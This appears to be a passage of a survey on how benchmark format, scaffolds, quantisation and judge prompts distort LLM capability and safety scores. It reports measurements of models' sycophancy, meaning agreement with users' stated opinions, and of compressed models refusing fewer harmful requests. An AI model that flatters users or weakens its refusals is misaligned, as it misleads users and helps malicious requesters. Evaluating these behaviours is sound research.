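The judge has no stored answer in any of these tasks, so they are probably harder than recognising "B" in a reply. Changed verdicts can also cancel out in an average. Even so, the results suggest that using a judge may move some prompt sensitivity from the model's prompt to the judge's rather than remove it.

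### The same question in four formats

The effects of output form and question format are hard to separate when benchmarks differ in both. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, and left out those that made no sense without their options. Every question had three wordings in each format, including multiple choice. A model counted as solving a question in a format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

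| Model | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | All four ÷ at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1% | 6.7% | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.0% | 15.3% | 0.21 |
| GLM4-9B | 76.7% | 12.1% | 0.16 |
| GLM4-32B | 89.9% | 26.0% | 0.29 |

The last column, Liu and colleagues' measure of robustness, understates how consistent the models are. A model could get about half the true/false questions right by guessing, which inflates the share of questions solved in at least one format. Fill-in-the-blank questions are also harder. GLM4-9B solved 24.8% of them, so it could not have solved more than that share in all four formats. It solved about half of those questions in all three other formats as well.

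The training experiment is more informative for anyone reading a multiple-choice score. Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B further on different versions of the same source questions and tested it on others:

| Further training | Multiple choice | Open questions | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2 | 26.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in all four formats, the rest multiple choice | 51.6 | 30.7 | 17.0 |
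| All questions in all four formats | 52.7 | 34.2 | 19.6 |

The multiple-choice training used as many training texts as the 30% mixture. It raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve the model's answers when it had no options to choose from. A developer who reported only the multiple-choice score could easily mistake the increase for a gain in knowledge. Training on all four formats helped with open questions too, though the improvement was smaller, at 1.2 points, on the open questions of BIG-bench Hard, which the researchers had not used for training.

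## Comparing safety and reliability results

A difference of a few points may change a model's leaderboard rank on a capability benchmark, but on a safety benchmark it can decide whether people call a model biased, or whether a developer can claim that a new version is more truthful than the last. Scores on some safety tests are also close to 100%, where a small change in the score means a proportionally large change in the number of failures. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on one form of a bias test and 99.2% on another, which is 12 failures in 120 answers compared with one.

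Comparing models from different developers is harder still. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that the leading developers all run in the same way. Developers differ in their procedures, their judges, the kinds of attack they consider and the number of attempts they allow an attacker. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

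### The same questions with and without options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a direct test of how much question format affects safety scores. Five models answered 220 questions in two forms. In one, the prompt listed lettered options and a program extracted the letter from the reply. In the other, the prompt had no options, the model wrote its own answer, and an LLM judge (Gemini 3 Flash) marked it. Each model answered every question twice in each form, once directly and once through a program that combined three answers to the full question, giving 4,400 records. Combining answers hardly changed the totals, so the results below pool the direct and combined answers.

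Three of the five tests concern safety. Each item in BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, has a passage about people from different social groups and a question that invites a stereotype. For some questions the passage gives the answer, and for others the right answer is that it can't be known. The sycophancy test measures how often a model agrees with a user's stated opinion, and a higher score means it agrees less often. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The other two tests, MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI, serve as comparisons.

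| Test | Questions | Score with options | Score without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Removing the options raised all three safety scores and lowered the MMLU score, so an evaluator can't convert scores between formats by adding a fixed number of points. Part of the MMLU loss comes from questions that refer to their options, a problem Borchmann also found in ARC. When the models answered directly, leaving out three such questions reduced the lettered format's advantage from 8.8 points to 6.0.

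The difference on facts about AI is not statistically significant, but the test had only ten questions. Its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points, so the true effect could be as large as the one on BBQ or TruthfulQA.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | BBQ, with options | BBQ, without | Sycophancy, with options | Sycophancy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
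| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.2 | 97.5 | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 75.0 |

On BBQ with answer options, GPT-5.2 scores lowest, 6.7 points behind DeepSeek V3.2. Without options, all five models are within 2.5 points of each other, and GPT-5.2 is level with Mistral Large 2. On the sycophancy test, changing the format shifts GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Opus 4.6's by 32.9.

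Most of the BBQ difference comes from the 28 questions whose passage gives the answer. On these, the models scored 91.1% with options and 99.3% without. On the 32 ambiguous questions, the difference was only about 2 points. The lower score with lettered options therefore doesn't come mostly from models guessing a stereotype when the passage doesn't give the answer, which is probably what many readers would assume from a low score on a bias test.

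Sycophancy results may differ between the two formats because the lettered prompt shows the model the agreeable answer, while the open form requires it to write its own. The study doesn't test this. It does rule out the possibility that the judge preferred answers of a certain length, since sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies were equally long on average.

The two forms differ in both the prompt and how the answers were marked, so the gap in scores measures their combined effect. A lenient judge could raise the scores without options even if the models behaved the same. An LLM check of 30 written BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but the sample is small, and a blind re-marking by people would be stronger evidence. Answer extraction failed on 10 of the 2,200 lettered replies, and five of those were counted as resisting sycophancy.

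### When a program drops the options

A scaffold can drop the answer options from a benchmark question without the evaluator intending it. Many applications use scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and pass text between the calls. In a map-reduce scaffold, one call splits the task into smaller questions, separate calls (the workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

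Suppose a passage says that an older man and a younger man asked for help with a computer, and the question is who found it difficult. The options are the older man, the younger man and "can't be determined". The first call might give one worker the question "What does the passage say about the two men?" and another "Which man was probably less used to computers?" The second worker's prompt leaves out the "can't be determined" option, so that worker is likely to name one of the men. The last call's prompt includes the original question and its options, but also a worker's answer that points to the older man.

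*Safety Under Scaffolding* traced 150 questions through such a program, 75 of which started with visible options. Option markers appeared in none of the 150 prompts for the first worker, 3 of the 148 for the second and 5 of the 125 for the third. The last call still received the original question and any options, so an evaluator who looked only at that call could miss that most workers had answered without them.

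In the main study, which used six models and four safety benchmarks, this scaffold lowered the average score from 75.9% to 68.6%. On TruthfulQA the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Two other scaffolds, which kept the question whole, each changed the average by less than one percentage point.

To see how much of the loss came from the missing options, the study repeated 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions with the options added to every worker's prompt. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe or correct:

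| Model | Direct answer | Options dropped | Options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery.

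Dropping the options lowered BBQ scores in the map-reduce scaffold but raised them in the format test. Models in the format test saw the whole question and could write that the passage doesn't say, whereas workers in the scaffold answer fragments and the last call must turn their answers into one of the listed options. DeepSeek V3.2's share of biased choices on ambiguous questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% in the scaffold. That figure matters to anyone who deploys the model in such a program, but it describes the model and the program together.

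### Safety claims about compressed models

Developers often quantise small models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits so that they fit on cheaper hardware. To check whether the compressed model is still safe, they usually run the same benchmark before and after. It seems reasonable to hope that any fault in the test affects both runs equally and cancels out.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show when this fails. Take a program that detects refusals. If r is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the program recognises, and c the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone, then

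measured refusal rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

If compression changes r but not s or c, the measured change is (s + c − 1) times the true change, so it is too small but has the right sign as long as the detector is better than chance. If compression also changes s or c, the measured rate can change even when r doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests both before and after compression. The detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal, but it recognises 90% of the original model's refusals and only 80% of the compressed model's, because the two models word their refusals differently. The measured rate then falls from 54% to 48%. The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares models from two developers that word their refusals differently.

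Abbas and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They rescored TruthfulQA, BBQ and HaluEval, in which a model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one, in both the cloze and the lettered format. ARC-Easy served as a control without safety content. For one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, compression to 4 bits changed accuracy on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions as follows:

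| Scoring method | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, summed log-probability | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Lettered, options in the published order | −13.6 |
| Lettered, average of two orders | −7.3 |

An evaluator could report from these figures that compression makes the model better at avoiding made-up answers, worse, or neither.

Much of the problem with lettered answers came from models preferring a particular answer position. HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, so SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% with the published order and 0.5% with the order reversed. In the cloze format it scored 47.6%, about what guessing would give. Compression to 4 bits significantly changed how often all eight models picked the first option, raising the rate in some cases and lowering it in others. On TruthfulQA, where the correct answer also comes first,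 10 of 32 lettered tests showed a significant effect of compression, compared with none of 48 cloze tests.

Option position doesn't fully explain why the lettered and cloze results disagree. Abbas and colleagues also rotated the options of the HaluEval, ARC-Easy and BBQ questions through every position, and the two formats still disagreed. Across 64 combinations of model, precision and question set, the changes measured by the two formats had a correlation of only 0.10. To estimate how much random noise could have lowered the correlation, they split each question set into random halves and compared the changes measured on each half. This gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze and 0.84 for letters. Two measurements of the same quantity with those reliabilities could correlate at up to √(0.70 × 0.84), or about 0.77, which is far above 0.10, so the two formats were evidently measuring different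 changes.

The control questions showed similar problems, so the disagreement isn't limited to questions about bias or truth. On ARC-Easy, accuracy fell to chance for three of the models when they answered with letters, and compression raised SmolLM2-360M's preference for the first option by 59.5 points.

Ten changes in accuracy were significant under the per-token cloze rule, but only one remained significant in the same direction under both other cloze rules. This was a 3.9-point drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Easy, the control. No effect of compression on HaluEval, BBQ or TruthfulQA was significant in the same direction under all three rules.

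One safety conclusion did hold, at least in its direction. Compressed to 4 bits, the models together refused fewer of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a set of instructions such as a malicious user might give. All the detectors and classifiers agreed on this, but not on the size of the change:

| Method | Change in refusals at 4 bits, in points |
|---|---|
| Corrected keyword detector | −4.7 |
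| WildGuard, a model trained to classify replies | −4.2 |
| Estimate adjusted with human labels | −3.6 |

By the adjusted estimate, harmful replies rose by 2.6 points. Harmless replies and detector errors made up the rest of the average drop in refusals. Four of the eight models refused significantly less often, with the largest drop, 18.5 points, in SmolLM2-1.7B. The other four showed no significant change.

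Two annotators labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately well before they resolved their differences. The adjusted figure assumes that the detectors make the same errors before and after compression. The estimated rise would disappear if the share of harmful replies among those with the same detector verdicts were 2.6 percentage points lower at 4 bits, and the labelled sample is too small to rule this out.

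The original keyword detector needed correcting because it recognised only a third of the refusals in the labelled sample. It looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but one family of models used a curly one. It also read only the first 200 characters, so it missed refusals that followed a long introduction. The sample deliberately included extra cases of both faults, but even without those cases the detector found only 60% of refusals. This difficulty persists with larger models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a keyword rule and an LLM judge agreed poorly on 11,622 replies (kappa = 0.35), and using the keyword rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

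### Twelve wordings for one judge

Using an LLM judge avoids problems with apostrophes but adds another prompt, the judge's own. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the wording of that prompt matters. Six models each responded once to the 400 requests for harmful material in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies with 12 different prompts.

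All 12 prompts defined harm in the same way, as specific information that helps someone carry out the harmful act. Half told the judge to assess each claim in a reply separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half addressed the judge as an expert, and half only described the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination. The table gives the lowest and highest share of replies that the judge called harmful:

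| Model that answered | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

DeepSeek V3's replies were identical, so the 24-point difference comes entirely from the judging. Rewording alone accounts for most of it. With the claim-by-claim method and an expert role, a prompt that called the judge an expert in AI safety assessment gave 13.3%, while one that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" gave 33.3%. The two prompts also differed in other words, so the job title may not be the cause.

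How much the share of harmful verdicts varied between prompts depended heavily on the type of request. It varied by 39.6 points for the 100 requests about copyrighted text, but by at most 5.4 points in the other six categories, and not at all for harassment. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average over all six models varied. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether a paraphrased song or book counts as harmful, rather than about weapons or hacking, so someone who read only the headline rate could easily get a more alarming impression.

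DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with all 12 judge prompts, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it, but the order of the models between them changed. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9% versus 5.8%) and a lower rate with another (15.0% versus 16.8%). A large gap between two models can therefore persist when the judge prompt changes, but a gap of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that the models differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged its own replies, which makes its place in the ranking less certain.

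Zhang had no human verdicts to compare with, so the study can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth. In a second experiment with three judge models, GLM-5 appeared to be the strictest, with an average harmful rate of 14.2%, but this may have been due to the wording it was given. GLM-5 received only the third version of each prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17% on those same versions.

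### Repeating a prompt and varying it

"Reliable" can mean that a model gives the same answer when someone repeats a prompt, or that it gives the right answer however someone phrases the question. These can come apart. In the invented example below, two models answer one question four times with each of two templates:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
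| Model B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

An evaluator who repeated only the first template would call model A perfectly reliable. Repetition measures the randomness in how a model generates text. Evaluators can nearly eliminate that randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the results would still depend on the template. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured both effects in judges and found that rewording changed more verdicts than randomness did.

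A model's answers can depend on something outside the prompt even if they stay the same when a test is repeated exactly. Programs usually process several questions at once, in a batch. Abbas and colleagues found that models compressed to 8 bits gave identical answers when the same batches were repeated. Rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of these models' answers, compared with at most 0.6% for the uncompressed models. In two of the six models, rearranging the batches changed more answers than compression had.

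The meaning of a safety score also depends on the number of attempts the test allows. A model that refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time looks fairly safe on one attempt, but if each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. Results from developers who allow different numbers of attempts are therefore not directly comparable.

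*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name, which has 544 simple prompts, many with pictures, in families of four related prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The main score, family pass^4, counts a family as solved only if the model solves all four prompts consistently over repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

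The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. On the stricter score, they got 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Weaker models lost far more. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family with retries and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

The results also suggest that errors are concentrated in certain prompts or families. Each family has 16 answers, from four attempts at each of four prompts. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The leading models did much better than that. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

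The four prompts in each family of the exam are closely related questions, not one question in four templates, so a model may fail one because that question is harder. The exam therefore doesn't measure prompt sensitivity in the same sense as the earlier tests of layout and wording. It also isn't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five test models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

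Press coverage has blurred the distinction between repeating a question and testing variants of it. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led and describes the exam as asking the same question many times. A reader would conclude that random variation explains the missing 8%, but some of it may come from a variant that the model never solves.

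### Two models that change places

*Safety Under Scaffolding* contains four comparisons of sycophancy in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two from the format test with 70 questions and two from the main study with about 500. Higher scores mean less sycophancy.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 questions, with options | 57.1 | 42.1 |
| 70 questions, without options, marked by a judge | 60.0 | 75.0 |
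| About 500 questions, with options, answered directly | 42.5 | 49.0 |
| About 500 questions, with options, map-reduce | 45.8 | 32.2 |

In the format test, GPT-5.2 leads by 15 points when the questions include answer options, and Opus 4.6 leads by 15 points when they don't. Rival companies could each publish one of these results, and both could be reporting accurately.

The sample has only 70 questions, though. Treating the two models' results as independent gives a standard error of about 8 points for the difference between them. Each 15-point lead is a little under two standard errors, so neither ranking is secure even within its own format. In the third row, which shows results on the larger set, also with options, Opus 4.6 is ahead by 6.5 points. The reversal within the format test therefore depends partly on which questions were in the sample.

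There is stronger evidence that the format affects the two models differently. Switching from multiple-choice options to written answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Opus 4.6's by 32.9. That 30-point difference is about 2.6 standard errors by the same rough calculation. On the larger set of questions, the scaffold also changes which model scores higher. With map-reduce, Opus 4.6 falls from 6.5 points ahead to 13.6 behind, a gap of more than four standard errors.

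An evaluator may therefore claim that Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 when the models wrote their own answers to these 70 questions and Gemini 3 Flash marked them. This is probably the most relevant of the four tests for a chat service, because users seldom give the model lettered answers to choose from. The claim should name Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and someone should check a sample of its verdicts by hand. The claim would also be better coming from another group, since Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the study's test programs. The results don't justify claiming that either model is less sycophantic in general.

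Llama 4 Maverick is easier to compare because it had the lowest score of the five models in all four tests, by a wide margin in the first three and by less than a point with map-reduce. An evaluator can say it agreed with users more often than GPT-5.2 did, with or without options.

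## Reporting a score that others can compare

Evaluators can make a score comparable by taking the main decisions before they see any results and publishing them with the number. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the score should support.
2. Choose the templates, with a rule for which ones count as fair.
3. Try out the extraction rule on questions outside the test set, then leave it alone.
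4. Run every model on the same questions with the same templates.
5. Report each model's mean and range over the templates, its parse rate, and the order of the models under each template.

### Before the first full run

The claim that model A knows more school science than model B needs a different test from the claim that model A will give a company's customers correct answers. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence for such a claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. (The 16% figure for statistical tests in *EvalSafetyGap* comes from the same review.) About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, so they may measure formatting skill as well as knowledge of the subject.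 Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting skill separately and letting the model retry.

How much prompts appear to affect a score can depend on which templates the evaluator counts as fair. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested several prompts on MMLU. Four of them gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were cut off. Messing excluded it because it changed the form of the answer. The prompts account for 2.7% of the variance in the average score without the fifth prompt, but would account for 70% if it were included and its cut-off replies marked wrong. Both choices are defensible, but an evaluator who decides after seeing the scores can pick whichever gives the conclusion they want.

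Language models can write the prompt paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked models by their average score over all the model-written paraphrases, then again after removing the faulty ones by hand. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly on every task but one.

ARC-Challenge has 1,418 questions outside its test set, which an evaluator can use to pilot the extraction rule. If the evaluator reads 100 randomly chosen replies and finds that the rule recorded every one correctly, the rule's true error rate is probably below 3%. The sample should include replies from every model, because a rule that works for one model's phrasing may fail on another's.

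### What a sampling interval covers

Suppose a model gets 80% of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error is then

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,172) = 0.0117

The 95% interval runs from 77.7% to 82.3%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, on each side of the score. It shows how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind, but not with other templates, because every answer came from the same template.

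Few evaluators state that their intervals leave out prompt wording. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, states this about its own intervals, which cover only the choice of its 225 scenarios. It follows advice from Biderman and colleagues to report separately the variation from the choice of questions, from repeated runs, and from the prompt or scoring method.

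Messing gives a formula that combines them. In a simplified form, for N questions and V templates, it is

variance of the mean score = σ²(questions) ÷ N + σ²(templates) ÷ V + σ²(interaction) ÷ (N × V)

The interaction term covers templates that help with some questions and hurt with others. The template term doesn't contain N, so adding questions can't reduce it. If scores vary between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula gives these intervals, leaving out the interaction:

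| Design | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| 1,172 questions, one template | ±4.5 |
| 11,720 questions, one template | ±4.0 |
| 1,172 questions, five templates | ±2.9 |

Adding four templates narrows the interval by more than a third, while using ten times as many questions barely narrows it. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. He had LLM judges do the voting. With 2,000 comparisons per model, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the interval contained that average much more often because it was wider.

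The size of the template term in practice is less clear. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of a model's performance variance, compared with Messing's 2.7%. They paraphrased questions from eight benchmarks, including ARC, or added typos, stray characters or extra context, without changing the right answers.

The two percentages are shares of different variances. Messing's is a share of the variance in the average score, where an answer that becomes right cancels one that becomes wrong. The Brittlebench figure is a share of the variance in individual answers, where both changes count. It also includes ordinary randomness in the replies, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once.

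Their results for newer proprietary models still show the risk of relying on one clean prompt. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst typo or spacing change lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The worst paraphrase lowered them by an average of 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

### Two models and five templates

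Here are invented ARC-Challenge scores for two models. Model B's parse rate is always 100%.

| Template | Model A | Model B | A minus B | Parse rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 81.0 | 78.5 | +2.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 79.5 | 80.0 | −0.5 | 99% |
| 3 | 82.0 | 79.0 | +3.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 74.0 | 78.0 | −4.0 | 91% |
| 5 | 80.5 | 78.5 | +2.0 | 100% |
| Mean | 79.4 | 78.8 | +0.6 | 98% |

An evaluator who ran only template 1 could report a statistically significant lead for model A. Both models answered the same questions, so Miller recommends a paired comparison:

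SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' per-question results. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so r is usually positive and pairing makes the comparison more precise. With r = 0.5, the standard error is 1.17 points and the 95% interval for A's lead is 0.2 to 4.8 points, compared with −0.8 to 5.8 without pairing.

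The other templates undermine this result. Over all five, A's average lead is 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the five are a random draw from a larger set of fair templates, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −3.0 to +4.2 points. The order of the models reverses on two of the five templates. The evaluator should report that the models are too close to rank.

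With template 4, model A's parse rate fell to 91%, but about 81% of its parsed answers were correct, much the same as with the other templates. So most of the drop in its score probably comes from replies that the program couldn't read. These failures matter if the claim is about using the model with software that has to read its answers, but not if it is about the model's knowledge of science.

Each model has given 5,860 answers, but the evaluator can't use that number as n, because each question accounts for five of them. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, ignoring the grouping by passage made the standard error three times too small. The simplest remedy is to average each question's five results and then treat the 1,172 averages as the data.

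Comparing more models also raises the risk of a false lead. Six models make 15 pairs, so testing each pair at a 5% error rate could easily produce one. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends Miller's method to any number of models. He tested it on six models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, and concludes that claims about their ranking hold up only after allowing for both the number of comparisons and the fact that the models answered the same questions.

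### Which summary to report

The same table supports four different headlines:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | 81.0 | 78.5 | How does the model compare with others tested the same way? |
| Average | 79.4 | 78.8 | What can someone with an ordinary prompt expect? |
| Best | 82.0 | 80.0 | What can the model do with a well-chosen prompt? |
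| Worst | 74.0 | 78.0 | How badly could an unlucky prompt turn out? |

Using a fixed standard such as OLMES takes the least work and makes new results comparable with old ones, but its prompt template may not produce typical scores. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on word puzzles, the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For one model, davinci, the original wording added 21 points on average.

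The best and average scores can give very different impressions. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a best score of 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. A developer who can fix one good prompt might be happy with either model. Someone whose users write their own prompts should avoid both. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

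Falcon's combined score is 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. The score is useful for choosing one model for many purposes, but a weak, steady model can score the same as a strong, erratic one, so readers also need the two components.

The lowest score from five templates isn't guaranteed to be the model's worst, because a sixth template could score lower. Like the format spread, the minimum depends on how many templates the evaluator tries. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use percentiles instead. They treat the 5th percentile as the result for a user with no skill at prompting, the median as the typical result, and the 95th percentile as what an expert could achieve.

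An evaluator who needs only the average score across templates can get it in one run by giving each question a randomly chosen template. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for the OpenAI models and repeated it 20 times for precision. This method doesn't give the range of scores across templates or the ranking of the models under each one.

### Should each model get its best template?

Using the same template for every model can be unfair to some of them. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates and found none that worked well across the models. A company usually adjusts its prompt to the model it buys, so a common template can lower a model's score because of a weakness that would disappear in use.

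The trouble is that the best of several scores is partly luck. If all templates are equally good for a model and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of σ, the best of K templates will on average exceed the true score by

σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)]

where each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 1 point, the gain is about 1.2 points for 5 templates and 2.5 for 100. A developer who tries 100 templates for its own model and one for a rival's therefore starts with a lead.

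The same thing happens when a developer submits many versions of a model and publishes the best result. Messing cites a study that found 27 private versions of Llama 4 had taken part in Chatbot Arena before launch. He estimates that 27 attempts would add an average of 56 rating points if one LLM judge scored them with one prompt, and 32 points if the scores were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

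Evaluators can remove most of the luck from a model's score by choosing its template on separate questions, such as those outside ARC's test set, and then reporting the result on the test questions. Every model should get the same candidate templates and the same number of trials. For buyers who will tune the prompt anyway, this is a better test than using the same template for every model. A published comparison should also report each model's average over a shared set of templates, because readers can't tell how well they would do at finding a good prompt themselves.

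### Estimating a hundred templates from a few runs

Running all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions with 100 templates takes 1.4 million answers per model. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, collects a small fraction of these and predicts the rest. In its simplest version, the probability of a correct answer depends on two numbers:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

θ measures how well the template works for the model, and β measures how hard the question is. This is the Rasch model, which educational researchers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the template takes the pupil's place. In the invented example below, two templates meet an average question and a hard one:

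| | Average question (β = 0.1) | Hard question (β = 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Good template (θ = 1.5) | 80% | 38% |
| Poor template (θ = 0.9) | 69% | 25% |

The program picks combinations of template and question so that each template and each question is used about equally often. It then finds the values of θ and β that best fit the observed answers, which takes a few seconds on a laptop. To estimate a template's score, it uses the observed results for the questions tested with that template and the predicted probabilities for the rest. More advanced versions also use the text of the templates, so that results for one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

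Maia Polo and colleagues checked PromptEval's estimates against complete results for MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. With 200 answers per task, typically about 1% of all combinations of template and question, PromptEval estimated the median accurately in most cases. Even its simplest version was clearly more accurate than averaging the few observed answers for each template. The 5th and 95th percentiles usually needed more data. For MMLU as a whole, accurate percentiles over 100 templates took about twice as many answers as an ordinary run. Someone who needs a low percentile for assurance will therefore usually need a larger sample than someone who wants the typical score.

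The complete MMLU results also help explain why studies disagree about how much templates matter. When scores were averaged over the 57 subjects, the spread between templates was fairly small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the spread averaged about 10 points for most models. A claim about a model's overall MMLU score is therefore much more reliable than a claim about its knowledge of one subject, such as anatomy.

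PromptEval's model assumes that a template that is better on one question is better on all of them. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared the gap between the best and worst templates on single questions with the gap on whole datasets. On average, 54% of the gap on single questions came from different templates suiting different questions. Much of this cancels out in a template's total score, so PromptEval can still estimate the total well, but it can't reliably predict which questions a new template will turn from right to wrong.

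### Robustness methods

Besides measuring sensitivity to templates, researchers have also tried to remove it. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on eight open models with between about 1 and 9 billion parameters. It used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten layouts each, to test whether each method reduced the spread in scores across formats compared with an ordinary prompt containing two examples.

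| Method | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Effect on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each answer's average log-probability over a batch of questions | 6 of 8 | Higher for all 8 |
| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities over several templates | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied layouts | Trains a small set of added weights | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

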